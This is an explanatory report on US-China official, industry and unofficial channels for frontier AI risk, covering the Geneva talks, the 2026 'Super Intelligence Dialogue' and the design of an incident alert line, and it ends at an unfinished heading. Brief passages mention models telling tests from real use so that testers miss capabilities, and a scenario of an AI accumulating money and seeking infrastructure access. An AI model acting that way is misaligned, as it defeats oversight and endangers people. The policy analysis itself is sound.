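# Official, industry and unofficial channels for managing frontier AI risks

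## The channels and the risks they are meant to manage

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Such models write software, answer expert questions in science and, when given access to tools, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Private companies (developers) build them, and the leading ones are in the United States and China. Only governments can make laws or sign treaties, yet officials often know much less about a given model than the engineers who trained it. Governments and developers communicate through several kinds of channel: official talks between governments, consultations with and among developers, and unofficial meetings of experts from different countries.

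Which AI systems count as frontier is a matter of judgement. Some laws set a threshold for the computing power used in training. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability instead. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, compiled the report with contributors from Chinese companies and from Chinese and Western universities. Its definition also covers agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, because the tools and permissions around a model change what the model can do. A government that wants to know whether a model is dangerous therefore has to consider how people will deploy it as well as how the developer trained it.

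### The risks

Misuse is the most immediate worry. A model that finds software flaws for a security team will also find them for an attacker. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It also covers biological and chemical weapons, which policy documents usually group with radiological and nuclear ones under the abbreviation CBRN. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is hard to measure how much a model helps, since an attacker needs materials and equipment as well as instructions.

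Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The evidence for this risk is thinner. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet pose it, but their evidence predates December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. They also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference still described the conditions that could trigger such a catastrophe as insufficiently understood.

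AI accidents can cross borders because a model developed in one country runs in many others. Developers cannot recall open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. An affected state may struggle to tell whether an incident is a malfunction, a crime or an attack. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) has published a warning that rival powers could easily misread a cyber incident involving AI as deliberate escalation. Of the 24 countries whose readiness the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

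A race between developers, or between states, makes all of these dangers worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, defines the problem as competition for strategic or economic advantage that raises the risk of releasing unsafe and error-prone systems. A developer that spends an extra two months on safety tests may lose customers to one that does not. Developers also have some reason for caution, according to the study, because they will want to avoid the public and regulatory backlash that would follow an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania. This restrains a company only to the extent that it expects its own product to cause the accident.

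Washington and Beijing recognise much of this list. The September 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers cyber and CBRN misuse and loss of control, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing from the Asia Society's centre for China analysis. The two governments differ more in emphasis. American officials have tended to concentrate on cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control, and Chinese officials on regime stability and self-reliance in hardware, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026).

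### The channels

In an **official dialogue**, or Track I, participants speak for their governments. *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, from the US Institute of Peace, cites the institute's glossary, which describes formal discussions that typically involve high-level political and military leaders. In September 2026, for example, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name comes from the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two sides plan to share testing methods and open a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

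**Track II** is the unofficial counterpart. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981 for informal contact between members of hostile groups or nations. The participants are usually academics, former officials and people from think tanks, who speak for themselves and cannot make commitments for any government. One such series, the China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security, held its thirteenth round in Dubai in November 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's account (2025), more than 30 participants worked through specific scenarios, partly to find out whether the two sides meant the same thing by "loss of control".

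**Track 1.5** lies between the two: officials join the outside experts, but in a private capacity. Some writers also use the term for meetings where private participants follow something close to government instructions, so the boundary with official talks is not always clear. The third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue met in Beijing on 25 August 2026 with AI on its agenda. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) lists Chinese government agencies and think tanks among the participants, with the Asia Society on the American side.

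**Developer consultation** covers any arrangement in which a government draws on what developers know. It ranges from a ministry inviting public comments on a draft rule to pre-release testing, in which government scientists examine a model for dangerous capabilities before the public can use it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate their advanced models.

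Developers use a **developer-to-developer channel** to share safety information or make agreements among themselves, with little or no government involvement. The main Western example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In one case described by the Asia Society, Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, to build classifiers, programs that flag dangerous nuclear content in a model's conversations. The Forum is now passing the method on to other developers.

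The table compares the five channels. Its entries describe the usual case, and individual dialogues depart from it.

| Channel | Who takes part | What they know | Whom they can bind | How confidential | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official dialogue (Track I) | Leaders, ministers, diplomats | Their government's aims and intelligence; often little about how a model works | Their own governments; developers only through domestic law | Closed talks, usually with a public statement afterwards | Months or years to reach an agreement; an alert line, once it works, could be much faster |
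| Track 1.5 | Officials in a private capacity, with outside experts | Official thinking and some technical knowledge | Nobody | Private, though officials stay cautious | Easier to convene than formal talks; governments must still act on the results |
| Track II | Academics, former officials, think-tank staff, some technical experts | Policy and science; seldom the details of unreleased models | Nobody | Private, with no need for a public consensus | Quick to take up a new subject; influence on policy can take years |
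| Developer consultation | One government and one or more developers | The model itself, sometimes before release | The developer, so far as it consents or the law requires | Public for comments; commercially secret or classified for tests | Weeks for a test; longer for a rule |
| Developer-to-developer channel | Safety and security staff of competing companies | The most detailed technical knowledge | Only the companies that agree, usually by a voluntary promise | Restricted to members, who still guard trade secrets | Potentially days, since no government has to approve |

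Private talks let people say things that officials "sometimes cannot or will not" say to each other, according to USIP. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who takes part in such talks, told NPR that people are more candid when they do not have to produce a public consensus. But frank technical conversation about dangerous AI may itself create danger, because the participants who can contribute the most also know the most sensitive information. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the US AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that a participant may pass on knowledge of how to build systems with greater offensive capabilities, or may accidentally reveal what their own side's systems can do.

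The channels differ just as much in speed. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, argues for unofficial talks and raises the concern that formal diplomacy may be too slow for the technology. Trump and Xi endorsed government talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, and in September the two sides were still setting a November deadline for the next meeting. Unofficial groups can start earlier. The long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University has taken up questions before either government had a settled position, according to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). But such groups cannot make decisions for governments. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist who takes part in similar talks, told NPR that they need some government support to work and do not make up for a lack of leadership.

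### Why nuclear arms control is an imperfect model

Nuclear arms control is the obvious precedent for rivals talking about a dangerous technology. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments owned the weapons, paid the people who designed them and could count each other's missile silos from satellites. When either government promised a limit, it could carry out the promise itself.

Most of the knowledge about frontier AI is held by small teams inside the private companies that train the models. Governments know some things that the companies do not, above all which nuclear or cyber details are secret and why. This is one reason the National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. Companies can also take positions separate from their governments', which Soviet missile factories probably could not. At the AI summit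 in Seoul in May 2024, China did not join the governments' statement, but the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the pledges for companies, as *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) recounts.

Unlike warheads, AI models are also commercial products, so a developer that holds one back gives up revenue and perhaps its place in the market. For that reason the Asia Society doubts that an arms-control framework would work for an agreement on testing and releasing models. Even modest steps meet resistance. A US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, so that agencies can run classified tests. Participation is voluntary, but some people in the industry and in politics see the order as the beginning of a licensing regime.

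AI also changes faster than the weapons that arms control treaties cover. A missile's range stays roughly the same during the years it can take to negotiate a treaty. In the single year before the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from under ten minutes of a human programmer's time to about half an hour, and that figure is already long out of date. Much of the gain came from work after a model's initial training, so a developer can improve a model without building anything that a satellite would see. Inspection is also harder, because pre-release test results do not reliably predict what a model will do in real use, a problem with no close equivalent in counting missile silos. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evaluation gap".

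The nuclear model fits better where governments control what they promise to limit. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Each president commands his own armed forces and can give that order. But neither knows enough to promise that a company's next model will be safe, or to say with much confidence how anyone would check.

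The Asia Society calls this problem the expertise-authority gap, meaning that different people hold the expertise to evaluate a frontier model and the authority to make decisions about it. CAISI, for instance, has more experience of testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but no power to stop a release.

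## Official talks between the United States and China

Official talks begin when two leaders agree that their governments should discuss AI. Each government picks a lead agency and a delegation, and the two sides work out an agenda. The delegations meet in private, each government publishes its own account, and officials then either arrange another meeting or stop pursuing the talks. The United States and China have gone through this sequence twice since November 2023. The first attempt ended after one meeting. The second has produced matching announcements and several statements by the leaders, but little public sign of technical work.

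### Woodside and Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping gave the first mandate for official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Their governments announced a new bilateral channel for consultation on AI, as Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* describes. The two delegations held their only session six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

Accounts differ on what the meeting that day was about. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say it was about military applications of AI. They write that the United States sent technical experts under Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, that China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Scott Singer, a fellow at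 the Carnegie Endowment who convenes unofficial US-China talks on AI, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans came for a detailed discussion of the most extreme risks from AI, while the Chinese foreign-policy experts wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

In both accounts, the Chinese side lacked technical expertise, but both are American views written two years after the event. The contrast between the two sides was probably less sharp than they suggest, since Chhabra and Center were policy officials themselves, and press reports at the time said that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, took part alongside the Foreign Ministry. The disagreement over what the talks were about is more important because it changes who was missing. If the talks were about weapons, diplomats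 were a reasonable choice and military officers were missing, but if they were about what a frontier model might do, China needed to send scientists.

The public statements afterwards suggest that the two sides focused on different concerns. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese side said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. Neither government announced a date for a second meeting.

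Singer counts the dialogue as a failure, but according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, it led to the leaders' understanding later in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The official talks on AI risk then stopped, and the American administration that took office in January 2025 inherited no timetable for them. In September 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that the gap, by then more than two years long, was remarkable given how fast the technology was moving.

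### The Beijing mandate

A new Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, did much to revive the talks. On 7 April 2026 the company said that the model had found previously unknown software flaws and would not be released to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Anthropic instead let selected organisations use the model to repair their own systems through Project Glasswing, which had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials therefore knew that an American company had a powerful tool for finding software flaws, but they could not examine it.

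Americans had their own reasons to talk. Bessent was warning that attackers could use AI for large-scale attacks on American banks, and Singer expected Chinese models to reach capabilities like Mythos's soon. The two sides also had more common ground than in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's.

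Trump and Xi gave the second mandate during Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but gave no details of its scope. Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks, a timetable the Chinese side did not confirm. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, seemed to have a wider subject in mind when he called for a "race to the top" on safety before the summit.

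Bessent's aim is difficult to achieve in practice because nearly all Chinese models are open-weight, and their developers cannot keep such models away from criminals or terrorists. An agreement that strictly required this would burden Chinese companies much more than American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander advise the United States not to press for it, because China would see it as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry and because American policy itself encourages open models. Their advice is diplomatically sensible, but if open release continues, a protocol between the two governments can keep a dangerous capability from non-state actors only until an open model has it.

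Chinese scholars writing around the time of the summit wanted a limited dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises and work on shared terminology. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said China would trade information on incidents and testing methods but would not submit to risk assessments defined by the United States alone. She also objected to using AI security as a general excuse for restricting open-source models or scientific exchange. These views were not official policy, but they suggest why a Chinese official might welcome talks on testing and still be suspicious of what the Americans hoped to get from them.

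### The Treasury and the trade channel

The United States chose the Treasury to lead the talks, although it neither trains nor tests AI models. Bessent was already running the trade negotiations with China, so he had a working relationship with his counterparts and direct access to Trump. It was less clear whom China would send. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that it might be Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. They worried that sending such a senior politician would turn a technical exchange into a political one.

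In the end China sent Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks. They met in New York on 20 September, about eighteen weeks after the Beijing summit. Chen (2026) had reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that these would be the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office. Despite its headline, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes consultations on economic and trade issues between He, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, and mentions AI only in its closing sentence. A separate AI session may well have taken place without Xinhua describing it, but the only participants the article names are economic officials.

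The advantages of this arrangement are that Bessent and He talk often, both can get an answer from their president, and neither government wants to cancel a meeting that also covers tariffs and soybeans. However, the negotiators are not AI specialists and have to divide their time between AI and trade. An American delegation that wants CAISI's expertise also has to get it from the Commerce Department, which writes the chip export controls that China resents.

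At this stage the talks focused on a modest goal, a line of communication for AI incidents. Berkowitz reports that Bessent spent the weekend before the summit working on it. Two economic officials can agree that such a line should exist without knowing much about how a model works, but someone else would have to decide what information to share through it.

### The September announcements

Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September. According to China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of the technology (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Trump said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it, according to the Chinese account in Sputnik's Chinese-language report on the name "super intelligence" (2026).

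Trump sounded different elsewhere, telling reporters earlier that month that "whoever wins with AI wins". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes this alongside Xi's call for human control. The Straits Times reported that, around the time of the summit, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. His officials therefore have a mandate to discuss risks, but also a strong hint not to agree to restrictions.

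The White House published the results late on Friday 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its own text on Saturday. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both texts, and the passages are similar enough to show that officials had negotiated the wording.

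| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

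The most visible difference is in what each side calls the technology. According to the White House, the two leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept calling it AI. This could matter because superintelligence, in technical writing, usually means a system far more capable than any human. An official who took the American text literally could argue that it didn't cover an accident with an ordinary model. Officials who know how the Trump administration uses the word are unlikely to be confused, but the risk is greater for someone who has to apply the text years later or in a hurry.

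The dates differ by one word. An exchange "by November" could be any conversation before the end of that month, including one in October, whereas "in November" sounds more like an appointment. The passages on AI leave out who would attend, which agency would lead and what the two sides would exchange, and they set no limit on any model.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up, and that the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Two days after the announcements, Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported China's endorsement of the result. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, was more doubtful. She told ABC News that both governments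 want to avoid a catastrophe but have declared how much AI matters to their rivalry, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. The September texts support her view, since nothing in them would require either country to give up any capability.

### Shenzhen

By November the agenda had grown. In a speech in New York on the 10th, Bessent said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. In May he had spoken mainly of non-state actors, and in September of incidents. Each subject needs different people. To discuss testing, the two sides need evaluators who have worked with frontier models, and to discuss human command they also need the armed forces.

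The presidents met on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting lasted an hour. Trump's opening remarks alone covered trade, American farmers, the Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear programme, so the presidents cannot have had much time to discuss AI.

Early accounts of the summit's AI discussion differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Trump also said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches rather than presenting an agreement.

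Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, 20 November. He told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip. His words, as reported by AsiaOne, contain two different rules. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first rule would cover a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, but the rule for major actions probably would not. "Involved" is also vague, because an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in the morning is involved in every strike that follows.

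China's published account neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. Xi had said much the same about human control in Washington in September, so his words in Shenzhen do not show whether the two men had reached a new understanding about weapons. The omission does not prove Bessent wrong, because official summaries leave things out. But the public evidence for an agreement on weapons is an American treasury secretary's description of an oral understanding. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained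 how the understanding would work.

The Super Intelligence Dialogue does not seem to have held a separate round in November. Neither government appears to have announced one, and the accounts of Shenzhen describe a conversation between presidents, not a meeting of delegations. American officials could argue that this conversation was the "next exchange" due by November. Even on that generous reading, there is no public record of the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had expected.

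Trump and Xi expect to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The meeting was already planned in July, when Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, cited sources who said that the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Officials' public statements about the meeting have concerned trade. The tariff cuts and the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, both still need a final decision. In Shenzhen the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. The plan could give the AI dialogue a timetable and a list of participants, but Xinhua does not link the plan to the dialogue.

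### How the talks break down

A poorly matched delegation is the easiest fault to fix. MacCarthy and Schonander want each government to pair senior officials with technical experts from the relevant agencies, so that each delegation has people who can follow the discussion and people who can act on it. Singer also wants the US government to prepare with frontier developers, partly so that its negotiators know what they must not reveal. Both sides benefit from discussing how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but explaining which prompts extract sensitive data from a model would be reckless. A negotiator without technical help might not see the difference. Developers have commercial interests in what their government says to a competitor's government, so they are better as advisers than as delegates.

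Export controls are harder to deal with. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese officials have reason to ask for relief whenever Americans ask for cooperation. Singer uses the term "chips for safety" for a bargain in which the United States would ease its controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. He argues that the United States should refuse, as it did in 2024. One good reason is that China could use the chips at once, whereas American officials would struggle to check whether a safety promise had changed how any company trains its models.

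The separation looks less neutral to China's government, which cannot buy the best chips and may suspect that safety talks are another way to slow its companies down. MacCarthy and Schonander take this suspicion seriously. They would keep chips off the agenda, but they also say that the United States should not use the talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, agrees with them only about keeping chips off the agenda. He favours tighter export controls and thinks they would not rule out cooperation on safety. But he also wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development, and if American negotiators adopted that aim, China's suspicion would be correct.

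So far the talks have continued despite the chip dispute. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, this time including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days later. This supports McGuire's view that controls and talks can coexist, although a presidential summit with a trade truce at stake is much harder to cancel than a working meeting of AI specialists. Bessent did little to separate the two subjects. In the interview where he described the military understanding, he also said that American developers had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports.

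Accusations of distillation cause a similar problem. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can save a developer much of the cost of catching up. The Next Web reported on 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the New York talks, that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. When the subject came up in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a later Reuters report. Developers everywhere use it, so the dispute is about permission and scale. It still damages a safety dialogue, because an American who believes that Chinese companies are copying US models will be reluctant to explain how those models work or how their safeguards can fail. Access to the models is even more sensitive. In June the US government restricted foreign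 access to two of Anthropic's models. It later lifted the controls on one of them, but the industry analyst Paul Triolo describes offering Chinese institutions access to the latest American models as "politically radioactive".

Talks can also stop over disputes unrelated to AI. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts only at Woodside, fifteen months later. In July 2024, two months after Geneva, China halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan.

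Routine may help a dialogue survive such shocks. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, published by IAPS, draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces have discussed safety at sea and in the air since 1998. It concludes that the two countries can sustain a dialogue when it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and gives both sides something of value. Regular meetings do not prevent interruptions, since China cancelled the maritime talks, among others, in 2022. But the talks resumed in 2024, with an established format and a subject that both sides already understood. The AI dialogue has no comparable routine to return to, and its subject has changed with almost every announcement.

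An agreement can break down even when both governments have accepted its wording. In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The Americans wanted to separate this from spying for national security, which both countries practise and neither promised to stop. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the pledge. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, which China denied.

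The 2015 wording was compatible with both positions. A government that regards advanced industry as part of its national security can treat the theft of an engine design as ordinary espionage. Anyone who alleges a breach has to prove the thief's intent as well as the thief's identity. The understanding that Bessent described in November 2026 is even more open to interpretation, because the two governments have published no common text. To write one, they would have to settle which military decisions the understanding covers, and whether a person must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

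## The US-China alert channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on an alert channel for AI incidents. Its main use is to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company's network during a test that had gone wrong, the engineers who found the intrusion would see connections from American servers and have no way of knowing that nobody had ordered it. A prompt message from the US government could tell them. As of early December, neither government seems to have announced that the channel was working.

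### What the two governments agreed

The commitment is one sentence in each government's September text. The headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* calls this a "nuclear-hotline-style" channel, which is more than either government promised in those texts. Bessent had made a more modest proposal in New York a few days earlier. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wanted each side to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events.

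That limit does not appear in the published texts. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. In November Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents and said each government would report on its own models. This would make the country where a model was built responsible for reporting, which is sensible for a model that runs on its developer's servers. It is much less clear who should report an incident involving an open-weight model that criminals in a third country have downloaded and modified.

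EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not name the staff at either end or explain what should happen after an alert. The governments have also not described what a message would contain. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that Bessent's published remarks gave no start date.

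Opinions differ on the agreement's value. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS says the line could become the first US-China mechanism specifically for AI crises. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, warns that people may remember the September summit as a "fatal blunder" at which governments and industry preferred ceremony to action. A more detailed agreement would probably have met resistance in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". An alert line is easy to accept on those terms because each government decides what to send, but this also means that either government can send nothing.

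### Earlier crisis lines

The two countries have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their defence ministries since 2008. Neither has a good record. When American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link. The Chinese military did not connect the call, as the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel recounts in a September 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. The call failed because Chinese officials had decided not to talk, not because of a technical fault, and China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

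Kimmel thinks the same could happen to an AI hotline in a politically sensitive incident. An AI alert should be easier to accept than Austin's call, though. Austin was calling about a Chinese balloon that his own forces had just destroyed, so whoever answered would have faced a complaint. An AI alert would usually come from the government whose model had caused the incident, and it would contain information that the other side needed. But in 1999 the United States was also at fault and had every reason to explain itself, and it still could not get through.

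A written message might work better than a telephone call, because Chinese officials are often unwilling to speak in a crisis before the leadership has settled on a position, and a duty officer can receive a message without saying anything. The Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963 carried text so that each side had time to translate and think. Since 1988, American and Soviet (later Russian) risk reduction centres, staffed around the clock, have exchanged notifications in agreed formats, mostly about routine matters such as missile launches and inspections. In 2013 the two countries extended the arrangement to cyber incidents, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interfering in the American election.

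Routine traffic also lets staff at both ends know that the line works and learn to recognise a normal message. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the US non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. A line used only in emergencies would give them little practice.

### Design choices

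*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of provisional recommendations, gives three examples of incidents the channel could handle: an autonomous system malfunctions, non-state actors steal a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or a compromised AI system attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. In 2024 Lawfare, a US website on national security law, published a more unusual scenario, in which China learns that a civilian model from a third country has begun accumulating money on the world's stock markets and seeking access to critical infrastructure. In Bessent's description, each side reports on its own models, so the channel would not cover this case.

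The US and China may find it easier to agree on threats from outsiders than on accidents. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China, and six people involved in unofficial dialogue or AI safety, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks. The topics with the best combined scores for feasibility and value included weapons of mass destruction, non-state actors and nuclear risk. The sample was small, and Kimmel found most respondents through personal contacts. Still, a government would plausibly rather report a terrorist's misuse of a model than its own country's mistake.

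The threshold for reporting accidents could be based on damage, which is roughly what Bessent proposed when he spoke of national security events, or on the chance of misreading. Under the second approach, a government sends an alert when the other side could reasonably mistake what it sees for an attack. This fits the channel's purpose better. If an American model accidentally entered a Chinese military network and did no damage, Beijing would still urgently want to know why it was there.

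According to the recommendations, existing lines fall short in speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. An officer answering a military telephone may be unable to judge whether a badly configured test is a plausible explanation for an incident. The Treasury has political access but lacks testers like those at CAISI, which has no authority over foreign policy. The most practical arrangement would be a duty desk in an agency that already operates overnight, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with a CAISI specialist on call and a named senior official who can approve messages. China would need an equivalent, perhaps at its national computer emergency response centre.

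Sun wants the two governments to name points of contact, agree on classes of incident and set emergency procedures, so that they can clarify facts and intentions early. A useful first message could be short. The sending government would identify the affected system, give the time the incident began, state that nobody ordered it, say whether the developer has stopped it, and list the server addresses involved. It would not need to explain how the model got past its safeguards. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

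Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China lack a common understanding of how to respond to a notice, so they could misread a technical event as an attack. Neither government is likely to promise not to retaliate, but both could promise to acknowledge a message within, say, thirty minutes and pass it to an official with the power to act. Without an acknowledgement, the sender cannot tell whether the warning has reached anyone with that power.

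The government receiving alerts should also be able to ask whether a model from the other country caused an incident. The victim's government will often notice the incident first, and if the channel carried only admissions of responsibility, that government would have to wait for the other side to come forward.

In September the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but neither government has said which line would carry news of a military AI accident. American and Chinese experts quoted in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government with only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. In that situation,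 a civilian alert that has to pass through a company, an agency and a minister would arrive far too late.

### An illustration, hour by hour

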